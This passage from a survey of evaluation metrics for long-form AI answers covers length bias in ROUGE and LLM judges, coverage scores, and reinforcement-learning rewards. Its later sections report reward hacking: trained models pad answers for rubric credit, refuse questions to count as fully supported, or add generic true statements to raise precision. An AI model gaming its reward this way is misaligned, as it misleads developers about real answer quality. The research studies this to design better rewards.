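Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, found that F1 does not serve its intended purpose of making summaries of different lengths comparable, because it changes non-linearly with length even when the same system writes all the summaries. In their pilot study, human raters preferred short summaries for verbosity but thought longer ones were better overall. A longer summary may therefore partly deserve a higher score.

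*Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (Schumann, Mou and colleagues, 2020) includes a baseline that uses the first n words of a news article's opening sentence as a headline. Real headlines in the data averaged about 8 words, so earlier studies had used the first 8. The baseline's F1 peaked at about 18 words, where ROUGE-1 was 4.2 points higher than at 8.

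With 8 words, recall and precision both averaged about 21%. With 18 words, recall averaged about 42% and precision about 18%. A rough estimate from these averages is that only about 16% of the ten added words matched, a lower rate than for the first eight. But F1 was between 21% and 26%, so a match rate above 13%, half the upper figure, was enough to raise it.

This difference was large enough to change whether a system beat the baseline. Two published systems that wrote about 15 words scored 23.2 and 24.7, ahead of the 8-word baseline at 21.4 but behind a baseline of similar length at 25.0. Schumann and colleagues recommend comparing only systems with similar output lengths. Longer outputs don't always score higher, though. One version of their own system, which picks out the most useful words in the sentence, scored 26.3 with 8 words, 27.5 with 10 and 27.1 with about 15. A system that chooses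 its words well probably peaks at a shorter length, because the words it adds later match less often.

F1 can also hide a difference in length. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, compared 12 systems that summarise news articles. GSum's summaries averaged 77.6 words, about 40% more than GLOBAL's 55.5, but the two systems' ROUGE-1 F1 scores were almost the same, at 45.5 and 45.2.

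The reference summaries averaged 54.9 words. A similar rough estimate gives GSum a recall of 55% and a precision of 39%, and GLOBAL about 45% for both. About 23% of GSum's extra 22 words matched the reference, almost exactly half of F1, so they left the score nearly unchanged. But GSum's summaries contained 44.5% of the facts that annotators had listed from the reference summaries, compared with 36.4% for GLOBAL's.

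### Automatic scores for long answers

More recent work finds that overlap scores can also fall with length. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports automatic scores for 5,236 answers from seven models, sorted by length into five equal groups. ROUGE-L fell as answers got longer, and so did BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words.

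This result and the cutting experiment can both hold if the score rises with length up to a peak and then falls. The answers that Krishna and colleagues cut were apparently below their best length, and many of the later answers may have been past it. The cutting experiment also changed the length of the same answers, while the later study compared answers by different models to different questions, so its longer answers could have been worse for other reasons.

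Language models that judge whole answers, by contrast, usually give longer ones higher scores. Xian and colleagues found that scores from Claude 3.5 rose with length on two of three question sets. Average scores from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 stayed fairly stable on those sets, but the judges gave fewer very low scores to long answers. On the third set, of open-ended questions, model scores rose with length more clearly than human scores did. The researchers write in their introduction that model judges have no significant length bias, but they report one in both their analysis and their conclusion.

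*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how the same model judge rated different answers to the same medical question, adjusting for the model that wrote each answer and the order in which the judge saw them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a rubric score 0.59 points higher. In six-turn medical conversations, the rank gain was 3.00 places. The adjustments rule out some explanations, but the longer answers may have been more complete, so preferring them is not necessarily a bias.

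A stricter test would change the wording without changing the content. *Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of automatic scores for translations, distinguishes adding more correct content from making the text wordier while its content and quality stay the same. Only a change in score in the second case clearly shows length bias. For long answers, the equivalent test would ask a judge to score a concise answer and a padded version with the same claims.

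People also tend to prefer longer texts, so a model judge that agrees with human ratings may simply have learned the same preference. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which evaluates spoken conversations, the preference for longer responses was 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues found a similar preference in human ratings of news summaries. Across the 12 systems, the correlation between average length and average human rating was 0.88 when raters saw the article but no reference summary, and 0.83 when they saw neither. The correlation was −0.55 when raters instead compared each summary with a reference.

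Length can also affect a judge's accuracy, separately from any preference for long answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) measures the accuracy of four strong judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, on six datasets. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of them. A fourth, which tests subjective preferences, showed no such decline, and some judges were more accurate on its longer texts.

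In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) compared overlap scores, length and model judges on the same task. Annotators read two long answers and an expert-checked reference answer, and chose the better answer or declared a tie. The researchers measured how often each automatic method made the same choice.

| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| People | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 53.2% |
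| ROUGE-1 | 55.5% | 49.7% |
| BERTScore | 54.1% | 52.4% |
| Length alone | 42.8% | 52.6% |

ROUGE-1 was clearly better than length alone in English but slightly worse in Chinese. GPT-4o beat both in English and was barely better than length alone in Chinese. A newer judge, GPT-5, averaged 62.5% across the two languages, while people averaged 79.9%. The pairs were deliberately hard, so these figures probably understate how well the methods separate a good answer from a poor one. Fan and colleagues suggest that overlap scores do badly because two long answers on the same topic share many words whatever their quality, and because extra text dilutes the important points.

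### Why overlap does not establish support

Overlap scores give every matching word the same credit, but one word can determine whether a source supports a sentence. Take the source "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries eight traffic lanes" and the generated sentence "The bridge opened in 1923 and carries eight traffic lanes". Nine of the generated sentence's ten words match, so its ROUGE-1 precision is 90%. Seven of its nine word pairs match, so its ROUGE-2 precision is 78%. Its sentence-level support is still zero because the date is wrong.

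A second document can hide even this small difference. Suppose the system also retrieved a page that reads "The architect was born in 1923 and died in 1990". Every word and every pair in the false sentence, including "in 1923" and "1923 and", now appears in the sources, so both precision scores are 100%.

Reversing a relation has a similar effect. If the source reads "police killed the gunman", the sentence "the gunman killed police" has a ROUGE-1 precision of 100%. A correct paraphrase, "An armed man died at the hands of officers", has a precision of 11%, because only "the" matches. With ROUGE-L, the reversed sentence's precision falls to 50%, still far above the paraphrase's 11%.

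Even a summary that takes every word from its source in the original order can still be wrong. The system of Schumann and colleagues writes headlines by deleting words from a sentence, so ROUGE-L precision against the source is always 100%. One of their source sentences reports that Fidel Castro, Cuba's president of the council of state, met a Chinese delegation. The 8-word version is "fidel castro 's president met with chinese delegation". Because the system dropped "Cuba", the headline means that Castro's president met the delegation, rather than Castro himself. The researchers present the example to show how their system controls length and don't comment on the error.

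Long source sets make high word overlap easier to reach by chance. Krishna and colleagues showed this by having their system write one set of answers from relevant Wikipedia paragraphs and another from random ones. They then compared both sets with the relevant paragraphs, which the system had not seen when it wrote the second set.

| Overlap with the relevant paragraphs | Model saw relevant paragraphs | Model saw random paragraphs |
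|---|---|---|
| Single words | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| Word pairs | 9.0% | 8.5% |
| Nouns, names and numbers not in the question | 34.4% | 31.7% |

The answers were almost as similar to paragraphs the model had never read as to those it had read. They also shared about 39% of their words with random paragraphs, so common words account for roughly three quarters of the 52.3%. Much of the rest probably comes from the shared topic, since any two texts about jellyfish will use some of the same words.

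This is evidence about whether the model used the paragraphs, not about whether they supported its answers. An answer from memory can happen to agree with a document, as about a fifth of GPT-3.5's sentences did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. But the same evidence shows that an overlap of about 50% is weak evidence on either question. The experiment used only seven paragraphs per question, and current research agents can read dozens of pages. With that much text, nearly every common word, and many names and dates, will appear somewhere in the sources.

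Overlap with a reference answer is no better as a sign of support. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary long answers with answers from a method that first selects source passages and then writes only from those. ROUGE-L against reference answers was 37.2 for the ordinary answers and 38.2 for the passage-based ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The automatic support scores differed much more, at 69.5% and 88.0%.

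The second method's answers weren't necessarily better supported, because the checker compared them with only the selected passages but compared the ordinary answers with whole documents. In a small human check that spelled out the context of each claim, the order reversed, with 90.9% support for the ordinary answers and 53.6% for the others. The selected passages often left out context, such as whom a claim was about. The ROUGE-L scores were nearly equal and did not reflect these differences.

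### Where overlap is still useful

Overlap with sources is a reasonable sign of copying, especially when it covers long sequences, because single words often match by chance but a run of ten identical words rarely does. The random-document test also provides a baseline. If an answer shares 39% of its words with unrelated paragraphs, only overlap well above that suggests a connection to the sources. Overlap with other documents on the same topic would be an even stricter baseline. Plan-based answers shared 93% of their word pairs with their sources, far more than a common topic would produce, so they almost certainly copied a lot. Copied text is often supported, but the Castro headline shows that deleting words can change its meaning.

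Exact matching is also a good way to check quotations. In the *LAQuer* experiments, a language model had to point to the passage that supported a claim. If its passage didn't match the source text, the system searched for a close match and, if it found none, prompted the model again, up to five times. Exact matching catches invented quotations, but someone still has to decide whether a real quotation supports the claim.

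Overlap with a reference works best when there are few ways to give a correct answer. In the study by Xian and colleagues, the correlation between ROUGE-L and human ratings was between 0.44 and 0.75 for factual questions based on Wikipedia pages, depending on which model had written the answers. It was between −0.02 and 0.53 for ambiguous factual questions, which have several correct answers, and between −0.14 and 0.29 for open-ended questions.

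ROUGE-1 recall can rank summarisers that differ clearly in content. Across the 12 systems in the study by Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, it had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the share of reference facts that the summaries contained. For the pairs of systems closest in that share, the correlation was only 0.09. Some of the overall agreement may come from length itself, because adding text can raise both measures but cannot lower either.

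## Scores that reward coverage, and what models do when trained on them

A support rate doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. The reply that called wind energy clean and mentioned "some challenges too" was fully supported but nearly useless. Coverage accounts for omissions by measuring the share of facts a good answer should contain that are present. Extra text rarely lowers coverage, so evaluators often combine it with a support rate.

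### Lists of expected facts

Coverage is easiest to measure when the prompt lists the expected facts. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, gave models a set of short statements and asked for a text, such as a biography, that included all of them and nothing else. Recall is the share of the statements that appear in the text, and precision is the share of the text's claims that match a statement. If the prompt has 20 statements and the text makes 24 claims, 18 of which each match a different statement, recall is 90%, precision is 75% and F1 is 82%.

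Here an omission lowers recall and an addition lowers precision, so padding can't raise the score. He and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on this task and raised its average F1 from 69.1% to 91.0%. The strongest existing models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the list exactly in at most 30% of texts.

Most questions don't come with such a list. Someone has to decide what a good answer contains, which is expensive and partly a matter of opinion.

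### A target number of claims

A cheaper method is to decide only how many supported claims an answer should have. If this target is K and the answer has S supported claims, then

Recall@K = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × Recall@K / (precision + Recall@K)

where precision is the supported share of the answer's claims. The next table scores three answers with different targets.

| Supported claims | Unsupported | F1@10 | F1@40 | F1@80 |
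|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 54 of 60 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 90 of 100 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With K = 40, the first answer has a precision of 95% but a recall of 19/40, so it scores 0.63. The other two reach the target, so their recall is 1 and their score depends only on precision. Both have a precision of 90% and score 0.95, even though the longest contains ten unsupported claims.

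Below the target, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K), where T is the total number of claims. This has the same form as F1 for word overlap, so new claims raise the score whenever the supported share of them exceeds half the current score. For the first answer, that threshold is 32%. Adding ten claims, four of them supported, raises its F1@40 from 0.63 to 0.66, but lowers its precision from 95% to 77% and increases its unsupported claims from one to seven.

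The choice of K can also reverse a ranking. The shortest answer scores highest when K is 10 and lowest when K is 40.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object that K is "semi-arbitrary". VeriScore, the evaluation method they use, sets K to the median number of claims extracted for a dataset, which may differ from the number in a complete answer. They also note that recall can exceed 1, but this applies only to S/K without the cap. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) call the idea of a target number brittle and trace it to a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues. In their view, the right number depends on the question and the level of detail requested, and can't be inferred from other models' behaviour.

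Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report S and precision separately. Qwen 2.5 32B averaged 21.9 supported claims with a precision of 51.4%, while the related reasoning model QwQ 32B averaged 27.3 with a precision of 38.3%. Reporting both numbers shows a trade-off that a single score would hide. But S has no upper limit, so it rewards length even more directly than F1@K does.

Calculating the number of unsupported claims from S and average precision can also give the wrong result. For Llama 3.1 8B, this method gives about 29 per answer, but the actual figure was 22.1.

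### Weighting facts by importance

Another alternative is to list facts for each question and weight them by importance. Jafari and colleagues retrieve documents about the question, have a language model extract short factual statements from them, and merge duplicates. A judge model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. Each rating r is rescaled to (r − 1)/4, and a fact's weight is a weighted sum of its two rescaled ratings. Importance-weighted recall is the total weight of the facts the answer covers divided by the total weight of all the facts.

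Suppose someone asks about a bridge and the list has three facts, with equal weight on relevance and salience.

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932 | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| It carries eight traffic lanes | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Workers repainted it in 1998 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

An answer with only the opening date has an ordinary recall of 33% and a weighted recall of 2/3.75, or 53%. An answer with only the other two facts has an ordinary recall of 67% and a weighted recall of 47%. Adding minor facts therefore raises the score less under weighted recall, but it still never lowers the score.

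Most of the published figures use the unweighted version. On LongFact, a set of open-ended questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini made about 38. Gemini had slightly higher recall (44.4% versus 42.6%) but lower precision (28.6% versus 38.6%). The lists of expected facts averaged 7.4 items, so Gemini's extra claims covered only about 0.1 more expected facts per answer.

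The absolute scores are hard to interpret. In biographies, no model covered more than 10.9% of the listed facts. The prompt used to build the lists asked for facts that were "unusual" and told the model to avoid general statements, so a good biography might leave many of them out.

### Counting a fact only if its citation holds

The two measures so far credit a fact wherever the answer got it from. TREC's RAGTIME track, which asks systems to write English reports from news articles in four languages, also requires supporting citations. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessors wrote an average of 16 questions and answers for each report request. A report gets credit for one of these answers only if a sentence states it and every document cited for that sentence fully supports the sentence on its own. A sentence that cites one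 fully supporting document and one partly relevant document therefore gets no credit.

Under this rule, no system covered more than about 23% of the expected facts in the reports that people judged. A low score can mean that a report left facts out or cited them badly, so grounded coverage should be reported with a separate support rate.

Each request came with two limits, 2,000 and 10,000 characters, so short and long reports from the same systems can be compared. The next table shows automatic scores for five of these systems. Each cell gives the short-limit score first, then the long-limit score.

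| System | Grounded coverage | Supported sentences |
|---|---|---|
| hltime-gpt5.searcher | 50.0%, 63.8% | 66.0%, 80.5% |
| genaius-question | 47.8%, 64.4% | 65.3%, 75.8% |
| las_ag_round_robin | 42.6%, 57.3% | 73.2%, 65.1% |
| IDACCS_extract | 36.5%, 60.4% | 64.6%, 56.3% |
| extractive_rag | 49.8%, 49.8% | 77.1%, 77.4% |

The last system apparently submitted the same reports for both limits, and its scores barely changed, so random variation in the scoring seems to be small. The other four covered more facts in their long reports, but the support rate rose for two and fell for two. The table therefore gives mixed support to Lawrie and colleagues' statement that systems are more likely to invent information as reports get longer.

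The GenAIus system probably also had a higher support rate but more unsupported sentences at the long limit than at the short one. Its team's reports averaged 9 sentences at the short limit and 31 at the long one. If this system was typical of the team's two systems, its unsupported sentences rose from about three per report to about seven.

These scores come from an automatic judge, and people assessed only the short reports. People rated 26.5% of the sentences in the GenAIus system's short reports as supported, while the automatic judge rated 65.3% as supported. The comparison between lengths would still hold if the judge overestimated support equally in short and long reports, but nobody has checked this.

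### Length and coverage at TREC 2026

*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely length and coverage are related. The team submitted seven systems to the track for cited answers, which limits reports to 1,024 words. A language model checked each report against a list of expected points and gave credit only for points the report fully supported. The lists for one batch of 17 topics were based on human judgment. For another batch of 25 topics, the paper reports results with both manual and automatically generated lists.

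Within topics, the average correlation between length and coverage was 0.42 in the first batch and 0.72 with the automatic lists in the second. Zendel and colleagues warn that length is confounded with system design, so the correlations don't show that writing more raises coverage, though they do suggest that the automatic evaluation may favour longer answers.

| System | Average words | Coverage, first batch | Coverage, automatic lists |
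|---|---|---|---|
| sol-research-first | 937 | 88.7% | 56.0% |
| sol-default | 883 | 86.1% | 56.3% |
| brief-hybrid | 834 | 90.9% | 56.5% |
| brief-base | 830 | 86.2% | 55.5% |
| owa-glm5 | 754 | 82.1% | 24.3% |
| facets | 613 | 84.1% | 33.3% |
| facetrag | 389 | 62.2% | 11.0% |

The table shows the confounding. The top four systems use the same writing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other three use other models. Among the top four, about 100 extra words made no clear difference, and the researchers found no significant differences in coverage. The system with the weakest coverage wrote the shortest reports, but it also used a different writing model and search method.

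Length can still matter in an extreme case. On one topic in the second batch, owa-glm5 wrote a 922-word draft, then received an instruction during a reviewing step to add a citation to the opening sentence. The model returned only the corrected sentence, 21 words long, and the system submitted that as the report. The submitted report scored zero on coverage.

People also didn't always prefer the report with higher coverage. In the first batch, assessors favoured owa-glm5 over sol-research-first on 13 of 17 topics, although it covered fewer of the expected points. The preference reversed in the second batch, where assessors had listed facts before comparing the reports, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

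### Rewarding citations

The choice of score matters more when developers train a model on it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each one a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward leaves out something important, the model may learn to get higher scores without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

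In an early example, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with separate rewards for expected facts, citation recall and citation precision (*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*). The rewards add 0.2 for each expected fact in the answer, each sentence that its citations support, and each citation that helps support its sentence, and they subtract 0.2 for each failure.

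The reward is a sum, not an average, so length affects it directly. A new sentence with one good citation adds 0.4, and one with a useless citation subtracts 0.4. Adding a sentence therefore raises the expected reward whenever its citation is more likely to be good than useless, even if it lowers the support rate. One of the two training methods stopped answers after five sentences on two of the three question sets, which limited how much a model could gain by writing more.

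Huang and colleagues report that citation recall and precision improved across the models trained this way, while coverage of the expected facts stayed level or rose. They also ran an ablation, training on correctness alone or citation quality alone, to see how each affected the other.

### Rewarding answers with no unsupported claims

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter reward in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. A long answer received 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for saying too little.

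This reward favours short answers even with the penalty for saying too little. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported. An answer with 14 claims is then fully supported 49% of the time, and one with 5 claims 77% of the time. If the short answer gets the full penalty, its expected reward is 0.57, still more than the long answer's 0.49.

The models did learn to say less. The next table compares two small open models before and after training. FACTS Grounding measures how well a given document supports the answer, while LongFact measures factual precision using web search. The support rate is pooled over all claims, so multiplying it by the average number of claims per answer gives the average number of supported claims.

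| Test and model | Pooled support | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Fully supported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, MiMo 7B | 85.2%, 94.0% | 12.1, 5.1 | 2.1, 0.3 | 35.0%, 79.4% |
| FACTS Grounding, Qwen3 4B | 83.6%, 93.1% | 7.1, 3.9 | 1.4, 0.3 | 47.1%, 79.4% |
| LongFact, MiMo 7B | 84.7%, 91.2% | 19.7, 14.5 | 3.6, 1.4 | 32.0%, 51.5% |
| LongFact, Qwen3 4B | 89.9%, 97.3% | 20.3, 14.3 | 2.3, 0.4 | 38.0%, 73.0% |

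Every measure of support improved, but the answers also lost supported claims. On FACTS Grounding, MiMo's answers shrank by 8.8 claims, and about 80% of that reduction was in supported claims. On a set of biography questions, the trained Qwen3 models refused to answer about 30% of the time. A refusal contains no claims and counts as fully supported.

Wang, Yang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep answers informative. One rewarded an answer if a judge found it more informative than the original model's answer, but this didn't noticeably increase the number of claims. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. It made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods on all three long-answer tests, possibly because it rewards unsupported claims too.

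### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to avoid short answers by rewarding detail as well as precision. For an answer with S supported claims out of T, checked against web search results, their reward is

R = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μB

where B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. Malformed answers get −1. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count.

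Because of the logarithm, each extra claim adds less to the reward than the one before. With natural logarithms and λ = 0.1, going from 20 to 40 supported claims adds 0.067 to the reward, about as much as a gain of seven percentage points in precision. With λ = 0.01, the same increase in claims adds less than a gain of one percentage point in precision would.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of the reward and tested it on six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

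| Reward | Average precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

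In the previous study, rewarding precision alone reduced the number of supported claims per answer, but here it didn't. One reason may be the "+1" in the formula, which is there to avoid dividing by zero. With it, an answer whose only claim is supported scores just 0.5, while an answer with 20 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.95.

Adding a small reward for detail raised precision further, to 74.5%, so the answers were better supported overall. The number of unsupported claims also rose, from 10.1 to 10.5, though a difference that small could easily be noise.

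These answers were also the least popular. The model had added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details weren't readily available, and then listed facts about immigration law. Precision and S both reward such an answer.

The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%. But with the heavier weight on detail, the model produced 88% more supported claims than the original and again lost more than half of the comparisons. It also produced 57% more unsupported claims than the version without a detail reward, although its average precision was only about one point lower.

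All of these versions made fewer unsupported claims than the original model, so the training helped by that measure. The researchers used versions of VeriScore for both training and testing, and did not check the results with human judges.

### Limiting coverage to what the model knows

A reward for coverage can lead a model to state things it doesn't know. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, try to prevent this by building the list of expected facts from the model's own answers. They sample eight answers to each question, extract the claims, and check them against Wikipedia. The list consists of the supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones.

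The reward combines the share of the checklist that the answer covers with the share of attempted checklist facts that it gets right. A false claim outside the checklist would affect neither, so a separate model also scores the truthfulness of every claim. Smaller terms reward general quality and penalise excessive length.

Li and colleagues report that this method balances precision and recall better than rewards based on factual precision, which consistently lowered recall. The method suits a model that writes from memory, but this kind of checklist can't reward the model for finding facts that none of its sampled answers contained.

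### Checklists that reward inclusion

Many developers now train models on broader checklists, often called rubrics, that specify what an answer to each question should include. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train Qwen 2.5 7B on medical questions. The reward was the share of the rubric's total weight that an answer earned by meeting the criteria. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

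A likely reason is that the checklists mostly reward an answer for including something. Criteria of this kind, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. The trained model satisfied 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%.

Three strong models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then compared answers from before and after training. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they had the checklist, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale of 1 to 7, their average rating for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80.

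Factual correctness may have fallen without a larger share of the claims being wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through training. As answers satisfied more of the criteria for inclusion, they made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of incorrect claims showed almost no relationship (−0.01).

The rating instructions assigned a 5 for one or two incorrect claims, a 3 for three or four, and a 1 for five or more. An answer that gets longer while its error rate stays the same will therefore lose points. Judges were also instructed to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This preference is reasonable in medicine, but it makes some of the reversal unsurprising.

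Using a better grader during training reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Overall quality on medical questions fell about twice as much with the weaker of two graders as with the stronger one. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with more criteria that penalize errors, the trained model's answers became 1.7 times as long, and overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between checklists and length as a correlation because they didn't train a model on a more balanced checklist.

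### Rewarding only what is necessary and correct

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward called FORK that treats checklist coverage as recall and adds a measure of precision. A model splits the answer into units of about one sentence, and a unit counts towards precision only if it is necessary and factually correct.

To decide which sentences are necessary, a grader finds the sentences that address each criterion and divides one point of credit equally among them. Suppose two sentences address the first criterion and only one of them also addresses the second. That sentence gets 1.5 points and the other gets 0.5, while a third sentence that addresses no criterion gets 0. The grader also sets a threshold for each answer. If the threshold is 1, only one of the three sentences is necessary, so precision is at most 33% even if all three are true.

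This differs from a support rate in two ways. A true sentence can lower precision if it repeats something or strays from the question. The grader also judges correctness without having to identify a source, so a high score doesn't show that any source supports the answer.

The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, so high coverage can't make up for very low precision the way it might in a simple sum. Ryu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on the same collection of medical questions and had GPT-5.4 score the results. The win rate is again measured against the original model.

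| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Characters | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Checklist coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| FORK, equal weights | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The ordinary checklist reward nearly quadrupled the length of the answers and almost halved their precision. Adding two general criteria to every checklist, one against padding and one against errors, barely helped, probably because they were too small a part of the total reward to outweigh the gains from adding content. FORK kept most of the improvement in coverage with answers less than half as long. A version that gave more weight to recall matched the ordinary reward's coverage, at 35.8%, with a precision of 49.0%.

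The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. The main comparison used the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, which emphasise errors and padding. With different instructions, FORK's win rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, but the win rate of a variant with a different precision measure rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. That variant's answers averaged 6,748 characters, almost twice as long as FORK's, so it isn't clear that FORK's shorter answers are better by every reasonable standard.

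## Comparing systems whose answers differ in length

When one system writes twice as much as another, a difference between their scores can come from length, text quality, or both. Evaluators mainly try to separate the two by giving every system the same length limit, cutting answers or sorting them by length, running each system at several lengths, or adjusting the scores statistically.

### A common length limit

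A length limit stops systems from gaining by writing indefinitely, but their answers can still differ in length. Under the 1,024-word limit at TREC in 2026, one team's seven systems averaged from 389 to 937 words, and the longer reports still tended to have higher coverage. Adding a minimum would make answers more similar in length, but it would also force some systems to pad theirs.

A tight limit also makes the evaluation partly a test of compression. If the limit is 500 words, a system that normally writes 2,000 has to compress its answer. It may lose to a system that normally writes 500 because it compresses badly, which matters little to someone who would use it without a limit.

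Two answers with the same number of words can have different numbers of sentences. A 500-word answer has about 33 sentences if they average 15 words, and 20 if they average 25. If 90% of the sentences in each answer are supported, the first has about 3.3 unsupported sentences and the second has 2.

### Truncation and length brackets

Evaluators can make lengths equal by cutting every answer after the same number of sentences. The result depends on where the unsupported sentences are. For example, if a 20-sentence answer with two unsupported sentences is cut to its first five, it scores 60% if both are among those five and 100% if both come later. Since the opening of an answer is often its best-supported part, truncation will tend to raise the scores of systems that write long answers. It can also remove a conclusion, or a citation that covered a whole passage.

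An evaluator can use length brackets to compare systems without altering their answers. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups, such as short and long, and compares systems only within each group. However, the questions in a group may differ from one system to another. Suppose two systems each answer 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and both average 95% support on the easy ones and 75% on the hard ones, regardless of answer length. System A writes long answers to 80 of the hard questions and 20 of the easy ones, while System B writes long answers to 20 of the hard questions and 80 of the easy ones.

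| | Long answers | Short answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 79% | 91% | 85% |
| System B | 91% | 79% | 85% |

The systems are equally good on every type of question, but there is a 12-point gap between them in each length bracket. Comparing only questions on which both answers fall in the same bracket would avoid this, but it would discard the remaining questions.

The same problem makes real results grouped by answer length hard to interpret. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) grouped a medical system's answers by length and compared their checklist scores. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 47%, those from 2,000 to 3,000 averaged 68%, and those from 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 71%. The paper's explanation is that very short answers leave out important content. That may be right, but the system could also have given short answers to questions it handled badly for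 other reasons.

Another option is to compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, AdapAlpaca, in which a judge model makes the comparison. This method keeps all the questions, but its result also depends on how good the reference answers are at each length.

### Curves over several lengths

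Running every system at several requested lengths gives a curve for each one, showing how its support changes as its answers get longer. The GPT-4o experiment, with biographies of 100 to 500 words, produced one such curve. The curves for two systems can cross, as in this invented example, which assumes 25 words per sentence.

| Words | Support, system P | Support, system Q | Unsupported, P | Unsupported, Q |
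|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 96% | 92% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 400 | 92% | 91% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 800 | 84% | 90% | 5.1 | 3.2 |

P is better supported up to about 460 words and Q beyond that. Evaluating them at a single length would have put one ahead without showing that the ranking changes with length.

A request for more detail changes what a model writes about as well as how much it writes, so the curves hold the questions and the system fixed but not the content. Models also interpret the same request differently. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 medical questions in Chinese. From concise to detailed, the median length rose from 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen's median "concise" answer was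 more than 60% longer than DeepSeek's, so the curves should use actual lengths rather than requested ones.

The main drawback is that testing three lengths requires three times as many answers and judgments. Zhao, Yang and colleagues ran the three prompts on only two models and a third of their open-ended questions. They then used the slope of the curves to adjust the scores of all ten models they compared.

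### Statistical adjustment and HealthBench Professional

A linear adjustment has the form

adjusted score = raw score − b × (L − L0)

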